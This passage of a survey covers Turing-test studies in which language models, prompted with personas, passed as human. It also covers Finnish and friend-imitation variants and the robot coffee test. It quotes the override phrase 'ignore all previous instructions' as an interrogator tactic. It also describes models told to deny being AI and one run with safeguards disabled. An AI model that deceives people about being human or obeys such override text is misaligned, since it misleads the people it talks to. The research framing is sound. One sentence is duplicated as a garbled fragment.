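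In the games with the students, for example, LLaMA with the persona won 49 of 108, or 45%. If the interrogators had tossed coins, it would have won that few about one time in five, so it passed. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true win rates that fit the data, runs from 36% to 55%. At the bottom of that range, interrogators would identify the human 64% of the time. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 45% from 50% would require about 600 games with the same machine, more than twice as many as any machine played here.

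Online participants judged GPT-4.5 and LLaMA to be human 42% and 47% of the time even without a persona. Neither rate was significantly below chance, so both models passed with this group. Both failed with the students, so Jones and Bergen say only that the models did not "robustly" pass without the persona.

ELIZA was included to guard against a machine passing because the interrogators were careless. Both groups of interrogators picked it as the human significantly less than half the time, so they cannot all have been guessing. But this only shows that the experiment could detect a machine that wins about a quarter of its games, and one that wins 45% is much harder to detect.

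Some interrogators had reasons for choosing ELIZA as the human. One thought it was sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. Others may not have been paying attention. A random guess is right half the time, so if all of ELIZA's 31 wins came from guesses, nearly half of the verdicts in its games were guesses. That much guessing would pull every machine's win rate towards 50% and could make LLaMA look harder to detect than it was.

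Guessing could not have given GPT-4.5 a win rate of 73%, because guessing moves win rates toward 50%. If every interrogator had guessed at random, GPT-4.5 would have won about 127 of its 254 games, with a standard deviation of 8. It won 185, more than seven standard deviations above that, and the confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 67% to 78%. Each interrogator met it only once, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people playing many games. The win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

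Strictly speaking, a machine that wins 73% of the time is distinguishable from a person, because someone who knew about the result could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. Interrogators judge a witness by their own idea of how humans and AI systems write, and GPT-4.5 apparently fitted their idea of a human better than most real participants did. Jones and Bergen add that people might have done as well as the model if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

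Their reply seems adequate, since Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with the machine, and being wrong more often surely counts. Jones and Bergen did not run the game between a man and a woman, so Copeland's scoring rule cannot be applied exactly. But GPT-4.5 would have failed under that rule only if the men in that game had fooled interrogators more than 73% of the time.

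### What interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and many did both. In 19% they asked a witness directly whether it was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's own examples included arithmetic and chess.

Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override the model's instructions. Few people tried either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics themselves worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

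Questions about the weather and about human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models easily answer questions about human experiences because their training text is full of descriptions of things like being in love. Yet in their two-party test in 2024, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. The two designs are not strictly comparable, but it would be unwise to rely on any of these tactics to keep working.

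Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were more accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions, or when they chose a witness because it didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge.

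The students were better interrogators than the online participants, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human 69% of the time. They asked more questions about logic and maths, and could ask about campus life, such as where to have lunch. But they did better with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions explains only part of the difference.

It is unclear whether knowing about AI helps people identify the machine. In the public test of 2023, people who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, and accuracy also improved with practice. In the studies of 2024 and 2026, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a reliable difference. But the participants in those studies had no training in detecting machines, and nobody told them after each game whether they were right. Jones and Bergen suggest trying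 experts, paying for correct answers and letting people practise with feedback, any of which might lower the models' win rates.

### Fifteen-minute games

Interrogators in the five-minute study did better against LLaMA in longer games, which suggested that more time would help them identify it. So Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and a time limit of 15 minutes. Nobody could finish early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt.

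GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMA won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed again. GPT-5's win rate was significantly above 50%, though only just, and LLaMA's was not.

Among online participants, LLaMA's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games by about ten percentage points in the 15-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% by about the same amount. Either drop could be chance on its own, but together they suggest that the extra ten minutes helped interrogators a little. GPT-5's 59% is also well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with online participants, but the model changed as well as the time limit. However, within the 15-minute games, sending more messages did not make interrogators more accurate.

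Fifteen minutes is still much shorter than the lifetime of letters that Harnad wanted, and Jones and Bergen accept that tests of an hour or more might be harder. But their experiment does answer the narrower objection that the models passed only because interrogators ran out of time.

### What software found in the same conversations

The conversations contained clues that most interrogators missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, gave AI systems 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute study and asked which witness was human. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text from statistical patterns in wording, was right in 89%.

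The persona made the machine harder for both language models and people to identify. Opus 4.6 identified the human in 96% of games when the machine had no persona, but in only 59% when it had one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 58%, and the human interrogators' fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the persona altered what the machine said and how casually it said it, but left statistical traces that people cannot see. However, GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, which both language models recognised every time.

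These figures call for caution because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on their text. Older models often did poorly as judges. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) had people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read transcripts of Turing tests, and GPT-4 was judged human more often than the real humans were.

None of this overturns the pass, since Turing specified an average human interrogator. But whether a machine is "indistinguishable" from a human depends on the judge, and a detector can easily identify the machine in a conversation that fools a student.

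### A test in Finnish

All of these studies used English, and the later ones drew on American students or paid online participants. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish and expected the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis struggled to pass as majority Finns.

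In May 2026, 36 people completed the experiment over the internet. Each played interrogator and human witness at the same time. In each round, the interrogator sent a question to both witnesses, saw the two answers together and made a provisional choice. After at least three rounds, the interrogator gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts with an identification ratio, which is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. They counted a verdict as undecided if the interrogator was uncertain. The ratio is 1 if everyone is right, 0 at chance and −1 if everyone is wrong. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. This was not significantly different from zero, so the model passed by their preregistered rule.

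But 36 games are too few to rule out much. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.97, so the standard error is about 0.16 (0.97/√36) and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Interrogators would get a ratio of 0.36 if they were right 68% of the time and wrong 32%, and −0.30 if they were right only 35% of the time. The result is therefore consistent both with a machine that people can usually detect and with one that beats real people by a wide margin. The test also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA, so we can't tell from the final verdicts how capable these interrogators were.

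In their provisional choices, interrogators often treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they explicitly gave this reason 23 times. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In most of these cases, the model had written the colloquial answer. Interrogators did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models. So they were not simply guessing, and the model's colloquial Finnish misled them.

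In earlier imitation games between groups of people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders rarely mastered the local way of speaking. ChatGPT 5.2 imitated it well enough that the clue misled the interrogators. Players made the same mistake in 2023 when they took a bot's typos as proof that it was human.

### Who deserves the credit for a persona?

The most serious objection to the three-party result is that it depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona but only 36% without it, and LLaMA fell from 56% to 38%. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) describes this as strong sensitivity to the prompt. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) counts 187 words of instructions in the persona prompt and 21 in the other. One could reasonably argue that the people who wrote the persona prompt understood what makes a witness seem human, and that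 the model merely followed their instructions.

The writers had also had a lot of practice. Before the main experiment, they compared five prompts on seven language models and kept the best. They had also tried dozens of machine witnesses in the 2023 test, where they, rather than any model, had found for example that telling a model to make more spelling mistakes generally helped it.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models nevertheless passed, because every AI system needs some programming or instruction. Even ELIZA's behaviour depends entirely on rules that a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Their argument is right as far as the rules of the test go, since Turing expected people to program the machine for the game and a prompt is a kind of program.

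The no-persona prompt still told the model what the game was and what it had to achieve, and a person given the same information would usually know how to behave. Jones and Bergen concede that even highly capable models could not easily work out what would seem human. In UC San Diego's account, Bergen likewise distinguishes being able to appear human from being able to figure out what that would take. The models of early 2025 had shown only that they could appear human.

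Jones and Bergen also argue that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. *HAL* (2026) takes a step toward this by having language models read transcripts of the three-party games and explain which witness seems human. Developers can then use the resulting list of human traits in training. Such training would not settle who deserves the credit, because people would still have chosen what the model should learn.

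A better argument for the models is that, with the same persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMA won 56%. The gap is too large to be chance, and the prompt they shared cannot explain it. The prompt describes a type of person and a way of writing, but the model has to invent consistent answers to whatever an interrogator may ask about that person's day, tastes or opinions. The model deserves credit for improvising those answers well, even though somebody else created the persona.

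The Finnish test bears directly on this objection because the model proposed the persona itself. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. It suggested a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. It also warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement, which people associate with chatbots. These suggestions closely resemble what Jones and Bergen had arrived at by experiment.

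The researchers added one instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human's. This prevented interrogators from using length as a clue, but it also gave the model some information about the human's answers, and Segersven and Henttonen say the instruction's effect on the result is unclear. The researchers had also asked for a prompt, which strongly hinted that one was needed. A model released after the first three-party results may have been trained on descriptions of personas that worked, in which case it was partly repeating what people had discovered.

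Even so, a model that can write its own persona when asked has some of the ability that Bergen found missing. The Finnish test included too few games to show how well such a persona works. A larger trial could compare a model-written persona with a human-written one and with a no-persona prompt, using the same model and interrogators.

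## Turing tests in which models could be told from people

In January 2025, two months before Jones and Bergen released their first three-party results, researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand reported that people could tell a language model from a human almost every time. The model was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released in late 2023. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, wanted to follow Turing's 1950 instructions more closely than anyone had before, so they set no time limit and ran both of the games that Copeland's scoring rule compares. (*A Rigorous Turing Test* reports the same experiment.)

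### The Canterbury games

The researchers ran 37 games of each kind, with 185 people from the university. The computer, GPT-4-Turbo, fooled the interrogator in 1 of its 37 games (3%). In the games between a man and a woman, the man fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 (57%), so GPT-4-Turbo failed the test by a wide margin.

The interrogator sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness, and had to wait for a reply before sending another message. Everyone had first practised on a bot with a few stock answers. To give a verdict, the interrogator stuck a note saying "computer" on one laptop and one saying "human" on the other, then left the room. Turing did not want experts on machines, so the researchers kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with the computer.

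Games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and games between a man and a woman lasted 24. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit stops interrogators before they have asked all they want to ask. They also found that the length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was right, but this finding is weak because the computer's games produced only one wrong verdict. The interrogators also decided when to stop, so confused ones probably played for longer than confident ones. Measuring the effect of extra time would require assigning time limits at random.

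The games between men and women also help to interpret the studies that models passed, which had no such games. The men succeeded 57% of the time (95% confidence interval about 41% to 71%), while GPT-4.5 with its persona fooled interrogators 73% of the time. The comparison is rough because different people judged the two experiments, but it suggests that GPT-4.5 would also have passed under Copeland's rule. The men's rate was not significantly different from 50%, so Temtsin and colleagues suggest that future experimenters could save effort by skipping the second game and using 50% as the pass mark, much as Jones and Bergen did.

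### Why the results conflict

The two experiments differed in almost everything that could matter.

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Best machine witness | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4.5 with a persona |
| Style set by the prompt | Formal, up to two sentences | Slang, usually under five words |
| Time | No limit, 14 minutes on average | Up to 5 minutes, 15 in the replication |
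| Interrogators | Members of the university, in person | Students and paid online participants |
| Games per interrogator | One | Four |
| Machine's win rate | 3% | 73% |

The prompt could explain a lot. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the university and to deny being a robot, but also to "answer in formal language" while frequently making grammatical errors, which is how few students chat. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, which Hager and colleagues reprint, told the model not to end sentences with full stops and not to try very hard to seem human. Jones and Bergen chose it after comparing several prompts, whereas the Canterbury researchers describe only a short check that their chatbot could keep up the imitation for ten exchanges. The Canterbury prompt also told the model to delay its answers. A language model cannot control when software delivers its text, so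 unless the researchers built in a delay, its speed may have given it away.

Prompts can have effects this large. GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half without the persona. The GPT-4 family could also do much better than it did at Canterbury. In a two-party test in 2024, interrogators judged a well-prompted GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time.

But a poor prompt is probably not the whole explanation. In the three-party study, GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA. If GPT-4-Turbo had the same chance in each game, it would win at most one of 37 games in fewer than 1 in 500 experiments. So either the Canterbury prompt was worse than having no persona at all, or the Canterbury interrogators were better at detecting machines.

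Each participant came to a laboratory for a single game, and an experimenter watched by video from outside the room, so they may well have been more attentive than some of Jones and Bergen's online participants. But in Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4.5 also won 69% of its games against the students.

Time is the least convincing explanation. GPT-5 won 59% of its games in the 15-minute replication, which gave interrogators about as long as the average Canterbury interrogator chose to take. The Canterbury interrogators could continue until they were satisfied, but that freedom seems unlikely to account for the difference between 59% and 3%.

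It isn't possible to tell how much of the remaining difference is due to the model, the prompt or the interrogators, because all three changed at once. Running the Canterbury procedure with a recent model, once with the formal prompt and once with the slangy persona, could settle much of the question. For now the results are compatible, since neither team tested the other's machine. Temtsin and colleagues went further than their data when they concluded that the claims made for current models in general were unsupported, because they tested only one model with one prompt.

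### Text with no trace, and judges who miss the trace

People may be unable to tell a machine's writing from a person's for two reasons. The text may contain no trace of its source, so that no judge could do better than guess, or it may contain a trace that the judges miss. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and point out that an ordinary Turing test cannot distinguish them.

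The experiment used written answers instead of live chats. People and GPT models read short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, and explained why a character had said or done something. The researchers discarded wrong answers so that judges could not identify the model by its mistakes. Each judge then saw a story with two answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to identify either the human's answer or the AI's. More than 3,800 people each judged one pair. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

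Zhao and colleagues report accuracy as sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well a judge can tell the answers apart, separately from any habit of choosing whichever comes first. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is how often a judge says "first" when the right answer is first, F is how often the judge says "first" when it is second, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A judge who guesses has a d′ of zero.

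To convert d′ into a percentage, suppose a judge has no preference for either position and is right with probability p. Then H = p and F = 1 − p, so d′ = 2z(p), and p is the proportion of the normal curve below d′/2. GPT-5's d′ of 2.01, for example, means it was right about 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not divide d′ by √2, as many textbooks do when judges choose between two options. A reader who assumed they had would get 92%.

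| Judge | Answers compared | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| GPT-4 | Human and GPT-4 | 0.79 (62%) | −1.11 (30%) |
| People | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The percentages are approximate conversions from d′, and those for GPT-4 are adjusted for its strong tendency to choose the first answer. The percentages for GPT-5 are probably too low because each pair received only eight verdicts from each kind of judge on each question, and the standard correction for such small numbers caps d′ at about 2.56, even for a perfect judge.

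People were much worse at identifying GPT-5's answers than GPT-4's, but most of the evidence distinguishing them from human answers was still there. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features of the answers, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. Its accuracy was 0.983 with GPT-4's answers and 0.925 with GPT-5's. So GPT-5 wrote somewhat more like a person than GPT-4 had, but people failed to identify its answers mainly because they missed the remaining clues. They had been able to recognize GPT-4's answers by their excessive length. GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long, and the best clues were now dense punctuation and a lack of typos, but people continued to treat length as a sign of AI.

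The wording of the question also mattered. Each pair contained one AI answer and one human answer, so identifying either one also identified the other. Yet people were right about 65% of the time when asked for GPT-5's answer and 55% when asked for the human's. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to choose the human. Future studies could test whether models win fewer games when interrogators have to choose the machine.

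GPT-5 was not trying to pass as human, which probably made the classifier's task easier. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples, while each person saw only one pair. The judges couldn't ask about anything that seemed suspicious, as a live interrogator can. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss a strong trace that a classifier detects, but not how well GPT-5 would pass as human in a conversation.

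It is also debatable whether a trace like this should count against a machine. Software can often tell two human authors apart by their punctuation and favourite words, but that isn't evidence that either of them cannot think. For Turing's purposes, failing to follow a conversation would count more against a machine. But any reliable trace is enough for someone who wants to know whether an online account belongs to a person.

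### AI as judge and interrogator

The psychologist Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test in 1996, in which the machine is the judge and passes if it tells people from machines as well as a human judge does. Results so far vary greatly between models.

GPT-4's 30% in the table is worse than guessing. It used length, the best clue, but tended to choose the longer answer whether it was looking for the AI or the human. GPT-5 used the clues correctly but described its use of them inaccurately. For example, its explanations gave a detailed answer as a sign of AI, although it tended to pick the less detailed answer as the AI's. People used the clues less well than GPT-5 but described how they used them more accurately.

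The best language models also did better than people on the Inverse Turing Bench, the recorded games that Hager and colleagues used, but many models did not. GPT-3.5 was right 40% of the time and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 at most 47%, against 55% for the original interrogators. More reasoning did not always help, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time with no reasoning and 58% with the maximum. Longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge, for AI judges or for people.

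Hager and colleagues also trained two classifiers on labelled transcripts. One used only word frequencies and was right 47% of the time, while the other, a small language model that could use word order and context, was right 78% of the time. Models and people in these chats seem to differ more in how they put words together than in which words they chose. Automatic detectors can do well on other kinds of writing too. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) found that two detectors reached 88% accuracy, clearly above human judges.

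AI interrogators have done worse when questioning witnesses live. Inc. Russia describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each asked hidden witnesses up to ten questions. The witnesses were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. Each model played a witness once with a short instruction to act human and once as a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes typos. The interrogators caught a machine in only 3 of 98 tests, and never caught one playing the runner. On average, they judged machines human more often than they judged people human.

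These interrogators were older than the best judges on the Inverse Turing Bench, and they spoke to one witness at a time, so they couldn't compare the machine's answers with a human's. Either difference could explain much of the gap. But the result suggests that being able to ask questions doesn't help an interrogator much if it has a mistaken idea of how people write.

### Imitation beyond conversation

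Most of these tests cover only conversation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) covered six tasks in 72,191 trials. The three language tasks were captioning pictures, word association and conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of a picture, listing objects in it, and predicting where a viewer's eyes would move. Judges saw a response and said whether it came from a person or a machine.

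The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that judges in the caption task recognised 67% of human captions as human and 46% of AI captions as AI, an average of 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Averages on the other five tasks ranged from 53% to 58%. The models included GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and several specialised vision systems. Most were far behind the models of late 2026, but people already had trouble recognising their responses as AI.

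A machine can score near 50% without imitating people well, as the eye-movement task shows. When the researchers laid identical eye movements over different pictures as a check, the judges did no better than chance. They could spot an absurd pattern, such as an eye that never left one random point, but otherwise had little idea what human eye movements look like. This is an extreme failure of readout, and it would let a mediocre machine pass.

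Zhang and colleagues found hardly any correlation between how well a model passed as human and its scores on standard measures of AI performance. A captioning system called GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on the usual measure of caption quality, but BLIP's captions fooled more people. Judges labelled exchanges between two copies of Blenderbot, a chatbot weaker than ChatGPT in most respects, as human 67% of the time, slightly more often than real conversations between people. These comparisons cover only a handful of systems, but they support a point critics have made since ELIZA, that a program can sound human without being capable.

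The same project included live games, with very different results. Interrogators used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo for up to 20 exchanges, and identified the machine every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the timing and length of its replies and its tendency to say it was an AI when a question touched on something unsafe. They then tried LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, in 188 trials with 28 people. The interrogators made some mistakes, but got better at detecting it as the number of exchanges grew. GPT-3.5-Turbo's complete failure may therefore owe as much to how OpenAI had trained it to behave as to how well it could converse.

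### Imitating a particular person

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game in November. In this game, an impersonator must pass as someone the interrogator knows, whereas a machine in Turing's game can invent any identity. The interrogator, the real person and the impersonator share a chat room for up to ten minutes and discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

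The researchers first had ten groups of three friends play without AI. Interrogators earned $5 for a correct guess and picked the right friend in 17 of 30 games (57%), which is not significantly better than chance. In the AI version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated the paper's lead author. Its instructions were based on a personality test, an autobiography and a description of the author's writing style, and it could search 434,085 messages to and from the author. The interrogators were friends who had known the author for six years on average, and nobody told them that an AI was playing.

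When the AI competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, interrogators took the AI for the author in 7 of 10 games. When it competed with the author, they correctly chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and interrogators would have needed to choose correctly in at least 15 of the 20 games to show that they could tell the AI from the author. The author played these 20 games two at a time, which probably made the author seem less natural.

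Afterwards, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. Friends mentioned too many emojis, a favourite phrase used at the wrong moment, and a failure to object when someone called the player incompetent. The system had exaggerated the author's habits.

The rules limit what the game can show because they made it hard for interrogators. Interrogators had to stick to the set problem, and the researchers warned players that they would lose their prize if they asked personal questions unrelated to it. They therefore couldn't check a friend's identity in the obvious way, by asking about something only the two of them knew. If friends can barely recognise each other under these rules, an AI that they fail to detect has not passed a very demanding test. Allowing personal questions would make the test far harder for the AI, although one with ten years of messages to search might know more of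 the answers than expected.

### Would stricter rules change the result?

Sceptics of the studies in which models passed the Turing test ask for longer sessions, expert interrogators and prizes for correct verdicts. There is some evidence on each, mostly from experiments with older models.

Temtsin and colleagues used the lengths of their own games to propose time limits. They recommend 24 to 34 minutes when experimenters run both of Turing's games, and think 44 minutes is close to no limit. For an experiment that uses only the game with the computer and a 50% pass mark, they recommend 14 to 23 minutes. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games fall just inside that range, so GPT-5 has already met the standard Temtsin and colleagues proposed for time and pass mark, though Jones and Bergen did not recruit and supervise their interrogators in the same way.

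Expertise seems to help a little. When Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, the experts recognised AI responses more often than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Telling ordinary judges after each practice trial whether they had been right made no significant difference. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer, but not the human's. None of these experts could ask their own questions. Expertise should help most when judges can, because someone who knows how language models fail can choose questions that expose those failures.

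There is little evidence that prizes make interrogators more accurate. Canterbury interrogators received course credit or a NZ$10 voucher whatever their verdict, and they were right 97% of the time. Friends in the all-human version of the Personal Imitation Game could win money and were right 57% of the time. The two tasks are too different for the comparison to show that prizes don't work, but interrogators can evidently do well without them. Prizes would probably matter most for online participants, who have little other reason to make an effort.

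Applying all three rules at once to a recent model with a good persona would be more informative. Interrogators who know the usual weaknesses of language models, have an hour or more, and have money at stake might well identify a machine that fools students in five minutes.

nterrogators who know the usual weaknesses of language models, and who have an hour or more and money at stake, might well catch a machine that fools students in five minutes.

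### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The best-known agreement on stricter rules is a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil predicted that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Long Bets, a website for public wagers, publishes the terms.

Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three humans, by typed messages. Each interview lasts two hours, so a full trial includes 24 hours of interviews, eight per judge. The judges then say whether each candidate is human and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two or more of the three humans. Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer meets both conditions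 in the same trial before the end of 2029. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus also specifies a two-hour adversarial Turing test.

Kapor argued, much as French did, that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a life among other people, and that a machine could not learn enough about these from text to pass as human in a long interrogation. The three-party results show that learning from text is enough to pass for five minutes and probably for fifteen. Two hours is eight times as long as GPT-5's longest games and gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, ask for more detail and look for contradictions.

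The bet remains open, and none of the experiments described here meets its terms. Even a computer exactly as convincing as the humans might need several attempts, because with only three judges and three human rivals, it would fail the ranking in many trials by chance.

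## The coffee test

Kapor doubted that a machine without a body could get through a two-hour interrogation, but typed questions test only indirectly what a body contributes. The coffee test is more direct because it requires a robot to enter a house it has never seen and make someone a cup of coffee.

### From Wozniak's prediction to Hall's rules

In 2007 the Brazilian magazine IDG Now asked Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak whether the age of intelligent machines was coming. He said it was, but very slowly, and that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post that quotes the interview at length, gives his reasons. The robot would have to walk to the house, open the door properly, go the wrong way and turn back, find the kitchen, and detect what might be a coffee machine. Wozniak thought people take 10 or 20 years to learn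 all this, and a robot would have to learn it too because nobody could program it.

The post replies that Deep Blue never had to learn chess, because its programmers did the learning and wrote down the results. Wozniak has turned out to be closer to the truth on this point, since the robots that now do chores in unfamiliar rooms rely heavily on models trained on data.

Wozniak's remark was a prediction. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, turned it into a test for a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded program could not. Hall reports in the institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* that the Turing test seemed both too hard and beside the point, since a machine has to fool a judge as well as show intelligence. He offered what he called the Wozniak Test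 as a "pons asinorum" for AI with a body, after the early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past.

In Hall's version, the testers put the robot at the door of an ordinary house or apartment. It must ring the bell or knock, explain itself to the householder, and enter when invited. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot may ask the householder questions, and will sometimes need to, but nobody may physically help it.

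Hall set no time limit and did not say in how many homes the robot must succeed. He came closest to setting a pass mark when he made a comparison with a ten-year-old, who he guessed could make coffee in "the vast majority of homes" after a week of being shown how and practising in different ones. If that means nine homes in ten, a single success proves little, because the kitchen may have been an easy one. The robot would need 29 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate is at least 90%.

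The rules also do not mention remote control, presumably because a robot steered by a person would so obviously miss the point. They now need to exclude it explicitly. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot whose owners can schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

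Later accounts often credit Wozniak with the test itself. A prediction-market question on whether any robot will pass before 2029 describes it as a benchmark he proposed. The question also leaves out the householder, so the robot does not have to explain itself or ask how anyone takes their coffee. A challenge that Wozniak did issue may have added to the confusion. Assembly Magazine reports that he dared inventors to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup. But a robot's makers could prepare for one particular house, which Hall's rules are meant to prevent.

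### Why a body was thought to matter

Harnad's Total Turing Test, which he set out around 1990, demands far more than the coffee test. To pass, a robot must be able to do everything that people can do with real objects and other people, so much like a person that nobody can tell the difference, for a lifetime if necessary.

Harnad's reason was that a program that handles only symbols can explain a word only with more words, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. He argued that for symbols to have meaning, some of them must connect directly with the things they stand for, and that a robot makes this connection when it recognises and handles those things. He also thought this answered Searle. Searle could memorise a program and carry out all its symbol work in his head, but he could not do the work of a robot's cameras and other sensors that way,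 because turning light into a signal is not done by following rules about symbols.

The coffee test samples a small part of this wide range of abilities. The robot does not have to look or move like a person, so a machine on wheels with three arms could pass. According to Adams and colleagues, the sample is informative because the robot has to combine vision, movement, speech and planning without anyone setting up the problem for it. In most robotics research, someone decides in advance what the task is and which objects matter. In a stranger's house, the robot has to work out for itself what matters, such as whether the coffee filters have run out.

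### What makes each step hard

Language models can hold a conversation, so explaining the visit to the householder has become one of the easier steps. Getting through the house is harder. Robots can somersault and dance, but Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* that a backflip follows a fixed sequence that never requires the robot to look at its surroundings. In an unfamiliar room, the robot needs to see both to work out which object an instruction refers to and to put its hands and feet where that object is.

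Finding the kitchen is closest to what robots already do commercially. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that companies use autonomous robots to deliver food in several cities and to carry goods around warehouses. Finding the coffee is a different kind of search, because the coffee may be behind a closed door or in a jar with no label, and the robot has to remember which cupboards it has tried. The householder can point to the right cupboard, but that helps only if the robot understands the gesture.

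Then the robot has to work whatever equipment it finds, which could be a kettle, a pod machine or a stovetop pot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, on twelve robotics benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. It reports that without demonstrations to study, the model struggled to figure out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms work, and where to place its own body to use them. Rivière and Denain list new appliance controls and familiar objects in unexpected states among the unsolved problems of household robotics. For example, a full coffee pot is heavier than a partly filled one and starts to pour at a smaller tilt.

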